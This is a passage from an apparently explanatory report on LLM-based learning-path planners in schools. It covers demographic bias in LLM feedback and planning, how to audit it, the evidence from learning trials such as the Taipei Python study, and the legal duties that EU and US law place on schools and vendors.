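| Has approved extra time for dyslexia | Time limits and the number of days | Topic and level |
| Comes from a low-income family | Information about financial aid | Topic, track and choice of universities |

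Some differences look kind but leave the student worse off. *Marked Pedagogies* examined LLM feedback on identical essays by students with different labels.

This 2026 paper found that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. For English learners and for Black, Hispanic and Asian students, the feedback also focused more on grammar and polish and less on ideas and evidence. A rater who scored only how encouraging the comments were would conclude that these students were treated better.

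Easier work can have the same effect. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero that a struggling reader who gets simplified texts all year will not progress towards texts at grade level. When a planner simplifies a text for Student C, it should also schedule the original, and the audit should check that it does.

### Why deleting the demographic fields is not enough

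Removing names and group labels before the record reaches the LLM is easy and blocks the most direct route for bias. But other parts of the record can act as proxies that reveal a student's group indirectly. A postcode can suggest income and race, a school's name may reveal its religion, and a student's own messages often show whether English is her first language.

Models can pick up indirect hints about a student's background. Weissburg and colleagues cite work by Kwako and Ormerod in which LLMs inferred demographic information from students' essays, and a study by Jeong and others in which programs that predicted maths scores were racially biased even though race was not an input. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats writing style as the cue, on the grounds that students reveal their backgrounds more often through how they write than through labels.

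Testers can check the effect of writing style in the same way as the effect of names. One version of Student A's message might read, "I don't understand why slope is rise over run," and another, "Why slope is rise over run, I am not understand." Two teachers first confirm that the messages show the same grasp of mathematics. If the planner then chooses easier topics in response to the second message, it is treating weak English as a sign of weak maths.

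Some proxies also carry useful information. For example, the name of a student's last school may indicate which topics she has covered. The developer can run the planner with and without each such field, and remove the field if the plans are no worse without it. If they are worse, the developer may be able to replace the field with more direct information, such as a list of completed units.

If the school deleted the fields everywhere, it could no longer compare results between groups. It is better to keep group information in a separate file that the auditor can read but the planner cannot. Requests for accommodation should still reach the planner, but as specific instructions, such as "allow 50 per cent more time", rather than as a diagnosis.

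### What has reduced bias so far

Giving the model better academic information has the strongest supporting evidence, which comes from Adamczyk and colleagues. But they tested this by changing the descriptions of invented students, and nobody has shown that a school product becomes fairer when it collects more data.

Instructions in the prompt have worked less well. When Shailya and colleagues asked models to suggest universities accessible from the student's region, Llama's average accessibility score rose from 0.31 to 0.40, but its reputation score fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Mistral's reputation score fell from 0.74 to 0.50 with no gain in accessibility. India scored zero for representation with all three models, with or without the instruction. These small models may have had too little information about universities outside a few countries for a prompt to help.

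Training a model to teach better doesn't necessarily make it fairer. TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained by reinforcement learning to follow good tutoring practice. Its gaps averaged 0.095 across the 12 combinations in Zhao and colleagues' study, slightly less than the original model's 0.113. But the gaps for first language grew in all three subjects, including from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths. The training had no fairness objective, so this result isn't evidence against training that has one.

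Choosing a less biased model is a reasonable step, but a later update can change the model's bias. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* cites experiments on student selection in which both the size and the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model. An update therefore makes earlier audits unreliable, so a school should ask for advance notice and a new audit each time.

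The design of the planner may matter more than any of these remedies. If ordinary code computes the admissible next steps from Student A's mastery estimates, her name cannot change the list, because the code never uses it. Her name could still affect how an LLM ranks or explains the steps, and it could affect the estimates if an LLM produces them. No study described here has tested whether this design reduces bias.

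None of them followed a student along a whole path, where small differences can accumulate. If a planner is five percentage points more likely to give an easy item to Keisha than to Claire at each of 20 steps, Keisha will do one extra easy item on average. The real gap may be wider, because easy items give her fewer chances to show that she is ready for harder ones. Testers can measure the gap by giving both versions of the student the same simulated ability, letting each answer whatever the planner assigns, and comparing their progress after 20 steps.

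## Measuring whether students learn more

The checks described so far examine only the plan. A plan can be valid, fit the student and stay the same when her name is changed, and she may still learn no more from it than from the next chapter of her textbook. Measuring whether she learns more requires a trial with real students, and there have been few. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest evidence each one offered. Only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

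### Scores that can rise without learning

A benchmark score describes what the planner produces, and the progress of a simulated student depends on the simulator. Neither involves anyone learning anything.

Satisfaction surveys involve students, but students are poor judges of their own learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test than students without it but did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so a survey would have missed the gain. Surveys can also suggest a gain that isn't there. Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant advantage on a test soon afterwards.

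Practice scores can be misleading when students have help. *Beyond Access* (2026) followed undergraduates in a statistics course. Those who used an LLM without restrictions had the highest average on one practice assignment, but on a quiz without help they scored 16 points lower than students who used a guided version. Students' own choices determined their groups, so the study can't show that the guidance caused the difference.

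Comparing students' scores before and after is no better. In the AI access experiment, students who were not allowed to use AI went from 30.6 to 56.3 per cent correct in a single session. Without a comparison group, a vendor could have credited a gain like that to its product.

### What a fair trial needs

To test whether a learning path helps students learn more, the comparison group needs a reasonable path of its own, with everything else the same. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI platform that finds weak areas, adjusts difficulty and marks written answers, with science students in English secondary schools. For four weeks, half the students used Medly and half revised the same topic with resources of their choice. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. This result helps a school decide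 whether to use Medly, but it doesn't show whether the choice of questions, the feedback or something else produced the gain.

Studies should assign students to learning paths at random, because keen students tend to use a product more and would have done better anyway. Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a student answered on Medly was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test, but they rightly do not claim that answering questions caused the higher marks.

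Students should take the final exam without AI, and it should contain questions that neither group has practised. The markers should not know which path a student followed. The Medly trial did not meet this second condition, because an AI marked the tests and the students' own teachers checked the marks.

Finally, researchers have to account for students who drop out. Of the 929 students who took Medly's first test, 285 did not take the second (27.7 per cent of the Medly group and 33.2 per cent of the comparison group). If Medly kept some students who would otherwise have dropped out, and they were its best scorers, the comparison would unfairly favour Medly. Removing the top 7.6 per cent of the Medly group's scores would correct for that worst case and roughly halve the gain, to about 0.17 SD if the scores follow a bell curve. Medly paid for the evaluation.

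### The Taipei trial

The best evidence on adaptive paths comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,047 students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course in the first half of 2025. Students who finished the homework and passed the exam earned a certificate they could use in college applications.

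All the students watched the same videos, took the ten modules in the same order and used the same GPT-4o chatbot, which gave answers only after a student had made an effort. Only the practice problems differed. Half the students, chosen at random, got a fixed sequence from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, a planner chose the difficulty of each problem. Students usually had to solve 15 problems per module, including at least two at each of the three hardest of the four difficulty levels.

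The exam was a two-hour handwritten paper with no devices, and outside graders marked it. The trial therefore meets most of the conditions for a fair test of adaptive difficulty. It did not test the choice of topics or the use of a student's goal, so it cannot show whether a planner should assign slope to Student A.

### How the planner chose each problem

The LLM read a student's successive code submissions and counted the serious attempts, ignoring corrected typos and layout changes. It also scored the quality of her conversations with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking about a concept than for demanding the answer. Other software, not the LLM, used this information to estimate her learner state and choose the next difficulty level.

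Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly here, because students kept trying until they succeeded and rarely succeeded the first time. Chung and colleagues instead estimated E, the number of serious attempts a student should need on a standard problem. E starts at c₁ + c₂ and falls towards c₂, her level when she has mastered the module. After each problem,

new E = c₂ + (E − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

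where τ is her learning speed and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. If c₁ is 4, c₂ is 1 and τ is 0.3, E starts at 5. An easy problem lowers it to 3.8 and a very hard one to 2.1. The formula thus assumes that harder problems always teach more.

A student's true c₁, c₂ and τ are unknown, so the planner estimates them with a particle filter. The filter keeps a weighted list of candidate values taken from earlier students. After each problem, it raises the weights of the candidates that best predicted the student's number of attempts. For example, if two equally weighted candidates predict two and five attempts on average and the student needs four, their weights become 0.34 and 0.66. A separate model sets the starting weights by predicting whether the student is a fast or slow learner in that module, partly from their earlier chats and code.

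The planner then picks a difficulty by model predictive control, which means it simulates the consequences of each option, takes the best first step and recalculates after every result. For each of the four levels, it simulates the next ten problems 50 times. A simulated problem earns a reward of 1 if its difficulty suits the student's progress, and 0.25 less for each level it is off. The planner measures progress by how much of the distance from c₁ + c₂ down to c₂ remains. Easy problems suit a student with more than 60 per cent of that distance left, and very hard ones suit a student with 20 per cent or less.

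The trial doesn't show that the LLM was necessary, because no group had the same planner without it. Evidence that the LLM helped is modest. In a small pilot, the LLM's count of serious attempts explained 14 per cent of the variation in students' results, compared with 8 per cent for the raw number of submissions. In simulations, removing the LLM-based information from the starting estimate lowered the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

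### The average gain

The planner group scored 0.150 standard deviations higher on the exam when adjusted for background, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. That is 3.5 points on a 100-point exam, where the fixed-sequence group averaged about 32.

This result covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. As planned before the trial, Chung and colleagues left out 94 students who dropped out or missed the exam and 29 whom proctors flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose planner started a month late because of technical delays and was active for only about half of their shortened course. That reason is sensible, but when these final-year students are included, the gain falls to 0.114 SD and is no longer quite significant.

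Other checks are reassuring. The fixed-sequence group lost 26.7 per cent of its students and the planner group lost 26.2 per cent. A larger share of the planner group said they had joined to learn skills for the AI era (43.5 against 32.0 per cent), but adjusting for motivation and other background hardly changed the result.

The most reasonable reading is a small positive effect that needs replication. Even if the true gain is 0.15 SD, a trial this precise would produce a significant result only about 60 per cent of the time, so one failed replication would not rule out an effect.

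### Who gained

| Students | Gain, SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Some Python experience | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Lower-tier schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| Higher-tier schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

The tiers reflect schools' entrance-exam scores. Chung and colleagues conclude that the planner can produce gains without widening inequality and may help close gaps. The table seems to support this, but a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the gains differ. An interaction test compares them directly.

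The estimated difference by Python experience was 0.249 SD in favour of beginners (p = 0.066), which is suggestive. The estimated difference by school tier was 0.145 SD in favour of lower-tier schools (p = 0.328), which is weak evidence.

The planner's possible effect on beginners is large enough to matter. Experienced students scored 0.41 SD higher than beginners with similar backgrounds on the fixed sequence, and an estimated 0.17 SD higher with the planner. The uncertainty in this estimate ranges from no narrowing of the gap to closing it completely.

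However, a beginner in Python is not necessarily disadvantaged and may have well-educated parents and a fast computer at home. Chung and colleagues recorded students' gender and parents' education but did not report gains separately by either, and they did not ask about family income in their survey.

### More engagement or harder problems

The planner group practised longer and made about 77 more attempts per student, although both groups solved about the same number of problems. In a statistical analysis, extra time or extra attempts accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues conclude that personalised sequencing worked by keeping students engaged.

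This analysis can't prove causation, because engagement wasn't assigned at random. A hidden factor, such as determination, could have raised both engagement and exam scores. By the paper's calculation, a correlation of about 0.3 between the unmeasured influences on engagement and those on exam scores would be enough to remove the effect.

The planner group got harder problems on average, which may explain its extra time and attempts more simply than greater interest does. The planner's own formulas give a very hard problem four times as many expected attempts as an easy one for a student at the same level.

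The planner may also have adapted to individual students less than its name suggests. In the simulations, it gave fast learners problems with an average difficulty of 2.76 out of 3 and slow learners problems averaging 2.68. A planner given each student's true parameters would have assigned slow learners problems averaging 2.27, and the simulated fixed sequence averaged 0.80. Some of the gain could have come from giving nearly all students harder problems sooner.

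To rule out harder problems as the explanation for the main trial's gains, Chung and colleagues analysed 28 pilot students who had received problems of random difficulty. Scores were 0.42 SD higher for each added level of difficulty, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant or to show that difficulty has no effect. Harder problems seemed to help experienced students most, whereas the gains in the main trial were among beginners. This is some evidence that difficulty does not explain all of the gains. A better test would add a third group that receives a fixed sequence of problems as hard as the planner's average.

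The extra study time also matters when a school interprets the result. Students gained 0.15 SD without more lessons or more work from teachers, but they practised longer.

### The claim of six to nine months of schooling

Chung and colleagues say that a gain of 0.15 SD equals as much as six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. They divide the gain by 0.20 to 0.30 SD, the amount that students in high-performing school systems learn in a year according to a World Bank framework.

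That framework describes general skills that develop over years. The Python exam covered material that many students had first met that spring, and people improve much faster on a new, narrow topic. In the AI access experiment, one session without AI raised scores on its own subject by 1.02 SD, which the same arithmetic would equate to more than three years of school.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites a more useful comparison, the median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised education trials that used standardised tests. The comparison is rough because the Taipei exam was not standardised, but it suggests that the Taipei result is respectable, not extraordinary.

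### Other trials of adaptive paths

Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons of adaptive learning systems, most of which did not use LLMs. By their classification, 14 found significant benefits, 12 did not, and five had mixed or conditional results. The choice of comparison seems to matter. Seven measured test scores and compared an adaptive system only with an expert's sequence, a sequence of rising or spiralling difficulty, or a simpler algorithm. Of these, five found no significant benefit, one was mixed and one was positive. Those five had between 69 and 212 students each, far too few to detect a gain of 0.15 SD, so they are weak evidence that adaptive sequencing doesn't help.

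A larger trial tested Doodle, which personalises work by fixed rules, with 1,900 children aged 10 to 12 in Belize. It found a significant gain in English but none in maths.

Few trials have tested LLM-based sequencing or planning, and most are very small. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, gave statistics undergraduates three practice sessions over seven weeks. In one group, an LLM chose questions to suit each student's earlier answers. A second group got a fixed sequence, and a third asked the LLM whatever they liked. On the final test, the first group averaged 78.2, the second 74.6 and the third 67.3. The first group did significantly better than the third, but not significantly better than the second.

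The gap between the adaptive and fixed groups is about 0.3 SD, twice the Taipei gain, but with 27 and 28 students in the groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 SD or more. The adaptive group also got feedback on its answers while the fixed group got none, so even a significant difference would not have shown that the choice of questions was responsible. The trial gives clearer evidence that students did worse when left to direct their own practice.

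*LearnMate²* (2026) tested a system in which an LLM writes a study plan, answers questions during the lesson and revises the plan after a quiz. Sixteen adults studied history with this system and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 30 minutes each. They scored higher with the system on both quizzes (13.4 versus 10.9 out of 15, and 7.9 versus 5.9 out of 10). But they took each quiz before the system revised the plan, so the revision cannot have raised their scores. The gain could have come from the plan or from better answers to their questions. In an earlier study of 24 adults, those who tried the planning feature took no quiz.

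*SocialCoach* (2026) has a better design for testing a planner. Every participant received a personal ten-session path for practising social skills, and for half of them the LLM revised the path after each session. Those with revised paths did better on every measure, including delayed recall, but each group had only five people.

Two larger trials tested tutoring rather than learning paths. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) tested a program that chose an LLM tutor's teaching style, with 359 Dutch high-school students. The tutor's replies scored 0.565 for teaching quality with the program and 0.569 without it, and the trial did not measure learning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) assigned 165 British pupils to different kinds of tutoring. Pupils who had support from the LearnLM model solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on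 the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. This result does not show whether the topics were well chosen, because a good tutor can help pupils even with the wrong topic.

| Trial | People analysed | What differed between the conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 770 | Difficulty of practice problems | +0.15 SD |
| Akgun and Toker | 55 in the two groups compared | Choice of questions, and feedback | +3.6 points, not significant |
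| *LearnMate²* | 16 | Planning and tutoring together | +2.5 and +2.0 quiz points |
| *SocialCoach* | 10 | Revision of the path | Higher averages, too few people |
| Harrison and colleagues | 644 | The whole product | +0.33 SD |

Only the Taipei trial isolates the path and has enough students to detect a realistic gain.

### Students whom the trials have missed

The Taipei students had signed up for a programming course that offered a valuable certificate. The other planning trials mostly recruited undergraduates and adults from university mailing lists. None of these trials shows how an LLM-based planner affects young children, students who did not choose to take part, or a student's overall choice of courses.

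Of these studies, only the Medly trial reports gains separately for poorer students. Students eligible for free school meals gained 0.28 SD and other students gained 0.35 SD, with no significant difference. However, the interval for the difference was −2.25 to 3.39 marks, and the average gain was only 2.56 marks, so poorer students could have gained almost nothing or twice as much as others.

Neither Chung and colleagues nor Harrison and colleagues report separate results for students with disabilities or students learning the language of instruction. The average across a school could therefore rise even if students like Student C did worse.

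### When some schools get the planner and others do not

A planner that works can still widen gaps if the schools that need it most are the least likely to use it well. In a survey, Campos and Singleton found that schools with more disadvantaged students scored slightly lower on an index of AI integration. Private and charter schools lagged further, by 0.23 to 0.44 SD, so richer schools are not always ahead. The index covers AI in general, not just planners.

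Students who have access to a tool may not use it productively. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's LLM tutor, did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring. At Gonzalez's school, staff reported little or no use of AI in their daily work, and she notes that students in schools like hers often lack fast internet and working laptops. The Taipei course, by contrast, had government support, teachers to supervise it and research staff who answered problem reports within 12 hours.

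Buying more AI is not an obvious remedy. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) describes poorer schools being drawn into spending scarce money on AI while chronically short of staff. The article comes from an outlet with a strong political viewpoint, but schools do face this trade-off. A district should compare a planner with what else the money could buy, such as human tutoring.

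Suppose 60 per cent of students in richer schools use a planner, but only 30 per cent in poorer schools. If the planner raises every user's score by 0.15 SD, the average gap between the two groups grows by 0.045 SD. If users in poorer schools gain 0.173 SD and users in richer schools 0.039, as in the lower- and higher-tier schools of the Taipei trial, the gap shrinks by about 0.03 SD. Whether unequal adoption does harm therefore depends partly on a difference in gains that the trial was too small to confirm.

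### A trial that a school district could run

A district can run a useful trial in one term with a single subject. All students take a baseline test, and then a computer randomly assigns the students in each class to either the planner or the teachers' usual order. Both groups get the same chatbot, materials and deadlines. If the planner tends to give harder work, a third group should get a fixed sequence of similar difficulty.

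The number of students needed depends on the smallest gain that would justify the cost. The table uses the same formula as the bias audit, with 80 per cent power. A baseline test reduces the number needed because it explains about half of the variation in final scores, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the two tests.

| Smallest gain worth finding | Students per group, no baseline test | With a baseline test | With a baseline test and 20% dropout |
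|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 697 | 355 | 444 |
| 0.25 SD | 251 | 128 | 160 |
| 0.35 SD | 128 | 65 | 82 |

A small district can pool its results with those of other districts that use the same tests. Assigning whole schools instead of individual students would require many more students, because students in the same school tend to have similar results.

Students should take the final exam without AI, and markers should not know which group each student was in. The exam should cover the full syllabus, including topics that the planner withheld from some students, because otherwise it would not show what students on a slow path failed to learn. A short follow-up test four to six weeks later would show whether any gain lasts.

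The district should analyse students in the groups it assigned them to, even if they hardly used the planner. It should report dropouts and study time for each group. If the planner group scored higher but also studied an extra hour a week, students on the usual path might have done as well with the same extra hour.

The district should also report results separately for students with low baseline scores, students from poor families, students with disabilities and students learning the language of instruction. It has to choose these groups before it sees the data. Detecting a difference in gains between two halves of the students takes about four times as many students as detecting an average gain of the same size, and comparing smaller groups takes even more. One district will rarely have enough students to determine whether gains differ between groups, but it can publish each group's gain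 with its margin of error so that others can combine the figures.

Harrison and colleagues point out that an AI product may change before a long trial is over, and they recommend short randomised trials that schools repeat as the product changes. The district should therefore record the model version, prompts and problem bank, and ask the vendor not to change them during the term. It should also write down in advance which results would lead it to buy the planner, extend the trial or stop. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25 SD, for example, the trial has not shown whether the planner helps, and a second term with new students would be more useful than a longer contract.

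## Meeting legal duties

Even a planner that helps students learn may come with legal duties for the school or the vendor. The duties depend on where the students are, who runs the planner and what the plan determines. Three cases show how much the answer can vary:

- **Practice recommender:** Student A uses an app at home because she wants to. It suggests exercises on slope, and nobody at her school sees the results.
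- **Coursework planner:** Her school requires the software. Quiz results decide which unit she studies next, and her teacher also uses them for her final grade.
- **Placement tool:** The school uses it to recommend which ninth-graders should take algebra and which should take a slower course.

### Place and operator

Which laws apply usually depends more on where the student is than on where the vendor is. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, covers an American company that sells a planner to a school in Lyon. In the United States, most federal education duties apply to schools that accept federal money, and schools pass them on to vendors by contract.

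The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Normally the vendor is the provider and the school is the deployer. But a school that prompts a general chatbot to sort students into tracks can become the provider because it has put the chatbot to a high-risk use, as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy explains. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the chatbot's maker has no duty to cooperate with the school if it clearly ruled out such uses.

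### What Europe counts as high-risk

The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it lists as high-risk. It includes some education systems because, as the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains, they may determine the course of a person's life. Three of the four education entries can cover a planner (the other concerns cheating in tests):

- systems that decide admission or "assign natural persons" to institutions
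- systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", as slides from Media and Learning (2026) quote the Act
- systems that assess "the appropriate level of education that an individual will receive"

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the entry on learning outcomes much more narrowly than its literal wording. Taken literally, the entry covers almost any planner in a school, since planners use results to choose what comes next.

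The practice recommender is not high-risk under the draft, because students choose to use it for informal learning and it leads to no recognised credential. A Google study notebook on a personal account fits that description. Once a teacher assigns the notebook to a class, its use is no longer voluntary, and whether it is high-risk depends on how the school uses the results.

The European Commission distinguishes formative assessment, which helps a student improve while learning, from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or closes a formal unit. Only summative assessment falls under the entry on learning outcomes. Software that adjusts difficulty to a student's performance is not covered, so the planner in the Taipei trial probably would not have been. But the draft does cover a learning assistant that reports grades, weaknesses and recommendations after each unit,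 because the teacher uses those reports for final grades. The coursework planner works the same way, so it is high-risk.

If the teacher stopped using the quiz results for grades, the answer would be less clear. The draft's entry on levels of education includes systems that determine the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" for a student to follow next. The draft does not specify whether a planner that keeps Student C away from vectors is adjusting difficulty, which is outside the list, or choosing the level of her next module, which is inside it.

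The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. A vendor whose planner can withhold whole units would be prudent to treat the planner as high-risk unless the final guidelines classify it differently.

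The placement tool is high-risk under two entries, because it assigns students to courses and assesses the level they should study. It remains high-risk even if teachers make the final decision. The European Commission does not list a similar tool as high-risk if students enter their interests and career goals for their own use and the school does not use the output. Such a tool could give biased advice without being subject to the high-risk duties. The models that Shailya and colleagues tested, for example, recommended lower-ranked universities to poorer students.

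### Exemptions that rarely fit a planner

The Act exempts a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions or prepares for a later assessment. A program that averages grades can qualify for the exemption, and so can one that drafts questions for a teacher to ask before deciding on a placement.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. Describing an individual learner's state without profiling is hard, so a planner on the high-risk list will almost never be exempt. One example in the European Commission draft seems to conflict with this, because it exempts a tool that uses apprentices' performance records to suggest improvements to tutors' course recommendations. The draft does not explain why this is not profiling,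 so vendors should be wary of relying on it. A vendor that claims an exemption must also document its reasons and register the system.

### Duties and dates in the European Union

The provider of a high-risk planner must manage the planner's risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works, keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and declare how accurate it is. For education systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself.

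A school that uses the planner must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep the logs for at least six months and tell students that it helps make decisions about them. A public school must also assess the effects on students' rights before first using the planner. The European Union now lets schools reuse parts of their data-protection assessment for this and has told its AI Office to supply a questionnaire. A student seriously affected by a decision can ask the school to explain the planner's role in it.

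Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | A ban on AI that infers students' emotions, for instance from a webcam, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 27 July 2026 | A softer duty to support staff's AI literacy, which no longer requires schools to ensure a sufficient level |
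| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for education systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A planner already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the LLM that orders the path counts as such a change. The 2030 deadline applies even if the design stays the same, and it presumably covers planners made for state schools.

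The amendments also make some fairness tests easier to run legally. European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which testers may need to compare results between groups. A new Article 4a lets vendors and schools use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A counterfactual audit should therefore come first, because it uses invented students. Testers may then be able to justify using the restricted data to compare estimates for real students with and without disabilities. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. It does not require testing by schools, or by vendors whose planners are not high-risk.

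### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any planner that processes personal data about students in the EU, whatever its class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

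Suggesting an exercise to Student A is unlikely to affect her significantly, but assigning her to a slower course probably would. The coursework planner is harder to classify because postponing one unit matters little, while postponing many could leave her without material she needs for the exam.

Consent is a weak basis for a school, since a student can hardly refuse freely, and the GDPR's preamble advises against such automated decisions about children. A person should therefore make the placement decision, and approving the tool's recommendation without considering it may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. A school that accepts nearly every recommendation could face the same argument. Human review can take a placement tool outside Article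 22 of the GDPR, but the tool remains high-risk under the AI Act.

### What changed in American civil rights enforcement

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, the Education Department's rules also covered disparate impact, meaning policies that disproportionately harm one group without intent to discriminate. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department removed those provisions on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment.

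The department argued that fear of federal enforcement had pushed schools into racial balancing. In reply, 60 civil rights and education groups wrote that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts had recognised the standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that districts may keep harmful policies if they know nobody will investigate.

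Since the change, the two meanings of fairness have different legal consequences for planners. If a planner gives Claire and Keisha different paths from the same record, someone can still file a complaint of different treatment under Title VI, although it is unsettled how courts will judge intent when an LLM reacts to a name. If a planner treats identical records the same but serves one racial group worse, the department will no longer count that as discrimination by itself. Students cannot sue over that disparity under Title VI either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot enforce disparate-impact rules.

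The administration also withdrew guidance, which explains how a department reads the law but cannot create or repeal a duty. In October, the Education and Justice Departments withdrew seven civil rights documents. *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) lists protections for English learners among their subjects. Walsh (2026) reports in *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean* that the departments call the documents "no longer enforceable". The review followed a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, as Modan (2026) explains in *Trump administration*.

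On 3 December, the Education Department announced that it was withdrawing 118 more documents. One of them dealt with AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026). *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that the department called the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said it was ending federal micromanagement. An expert told Modan that schools would be confused.

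| Subject | What the guidance did | Statutes that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory AI | Gave examples of AI uses that might lead to a civil rights investigation, such as a detector that wrongly flags English learners' essays | Title VI; Title IX (sex); Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act |
| English learners | Explained how the departments expected schools to protect these students | Title VI; the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 |
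| Inclusion in special education | Explained how schools should include students with disabilities | The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA); Section 504 |

The Equal Educational Opportunities Act matters most for Student C. It requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers that impede equal participation, and individuals can sue under it. A school that let a planner hold her back for weeks because she misread English word problems would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate action.

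Schools also have to be careful about how they correct a gap. Education Week's *Trump Administration Moves to Limit Fixes for Systemic Racism in Schools* (2026) reports that the administration has restricted remedies for racial disparities. Offering a first-language quiz to every student who needs one is much safer than setting a different mastery threshold for each racial group, which would treat students differently by race.

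### Student records and disability

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires written consent before a school discloses identifiable student records. A school can share them with a planner vendor without consent if the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the vendor handles the records, and the vendor uses them only for the agreed purpose. A contract that lets the vendor train unrelated products on student records would be hard to fit within that exception.

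Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. These rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or starts college. A learner state that the vendor keeps for the school is probably part of those records, so the school should be able to produce it in a form parents can read. For children under 13, a separate federal online privacy law requires parental consent before a commercial service collects personal information, although schools often give that consent for educational uses.

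Disability law comes closest to requiring the checks on mastery estimates described earlier. When a school evaluates a child for special education, IDEA requires assessments that are valid for their purpose, do not discriminate by race or culture, and use the language and form most likely to give accurate results. The school may not base its decision on a single measure. The rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act similarly require that a test reflect what a student knows rather than the student's impaired sight, movement or speech, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. They also leave placement to a group that knows the child and understands the data.

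If staff use a planner's mastery estimates to decide on special education, the rules for special education evaluations apply to that use. An estimate that is low because of a student's hand tremor, rather than because the student doesn't understand vectors, would not meet them. A planner that only chooses the next algebra exercise is not conducting such an evaluation, but it still cannot override the services in a student's individualised education programme.

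### State laws

States regulate student data more often than they regulate automated decisions. Since 2016, California's student privacy law has limited how online school services can profile students, and New York has its own contract and security rules.

Laws aimed at AI decisions vary widely. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but its law does not treat disparate impact alone as proof of intent. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that automate significant decisions, including admission to academic programmes, to give notice and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. The regulations bind larger for-profit companies, not public schools, so they matter more to a private training firm than to a school district. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered decisions about educational opportunities,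 but legislators postponed it before it took effect, so a school there should check the current text and starting date before buying a placement tool.

### Product standards in England

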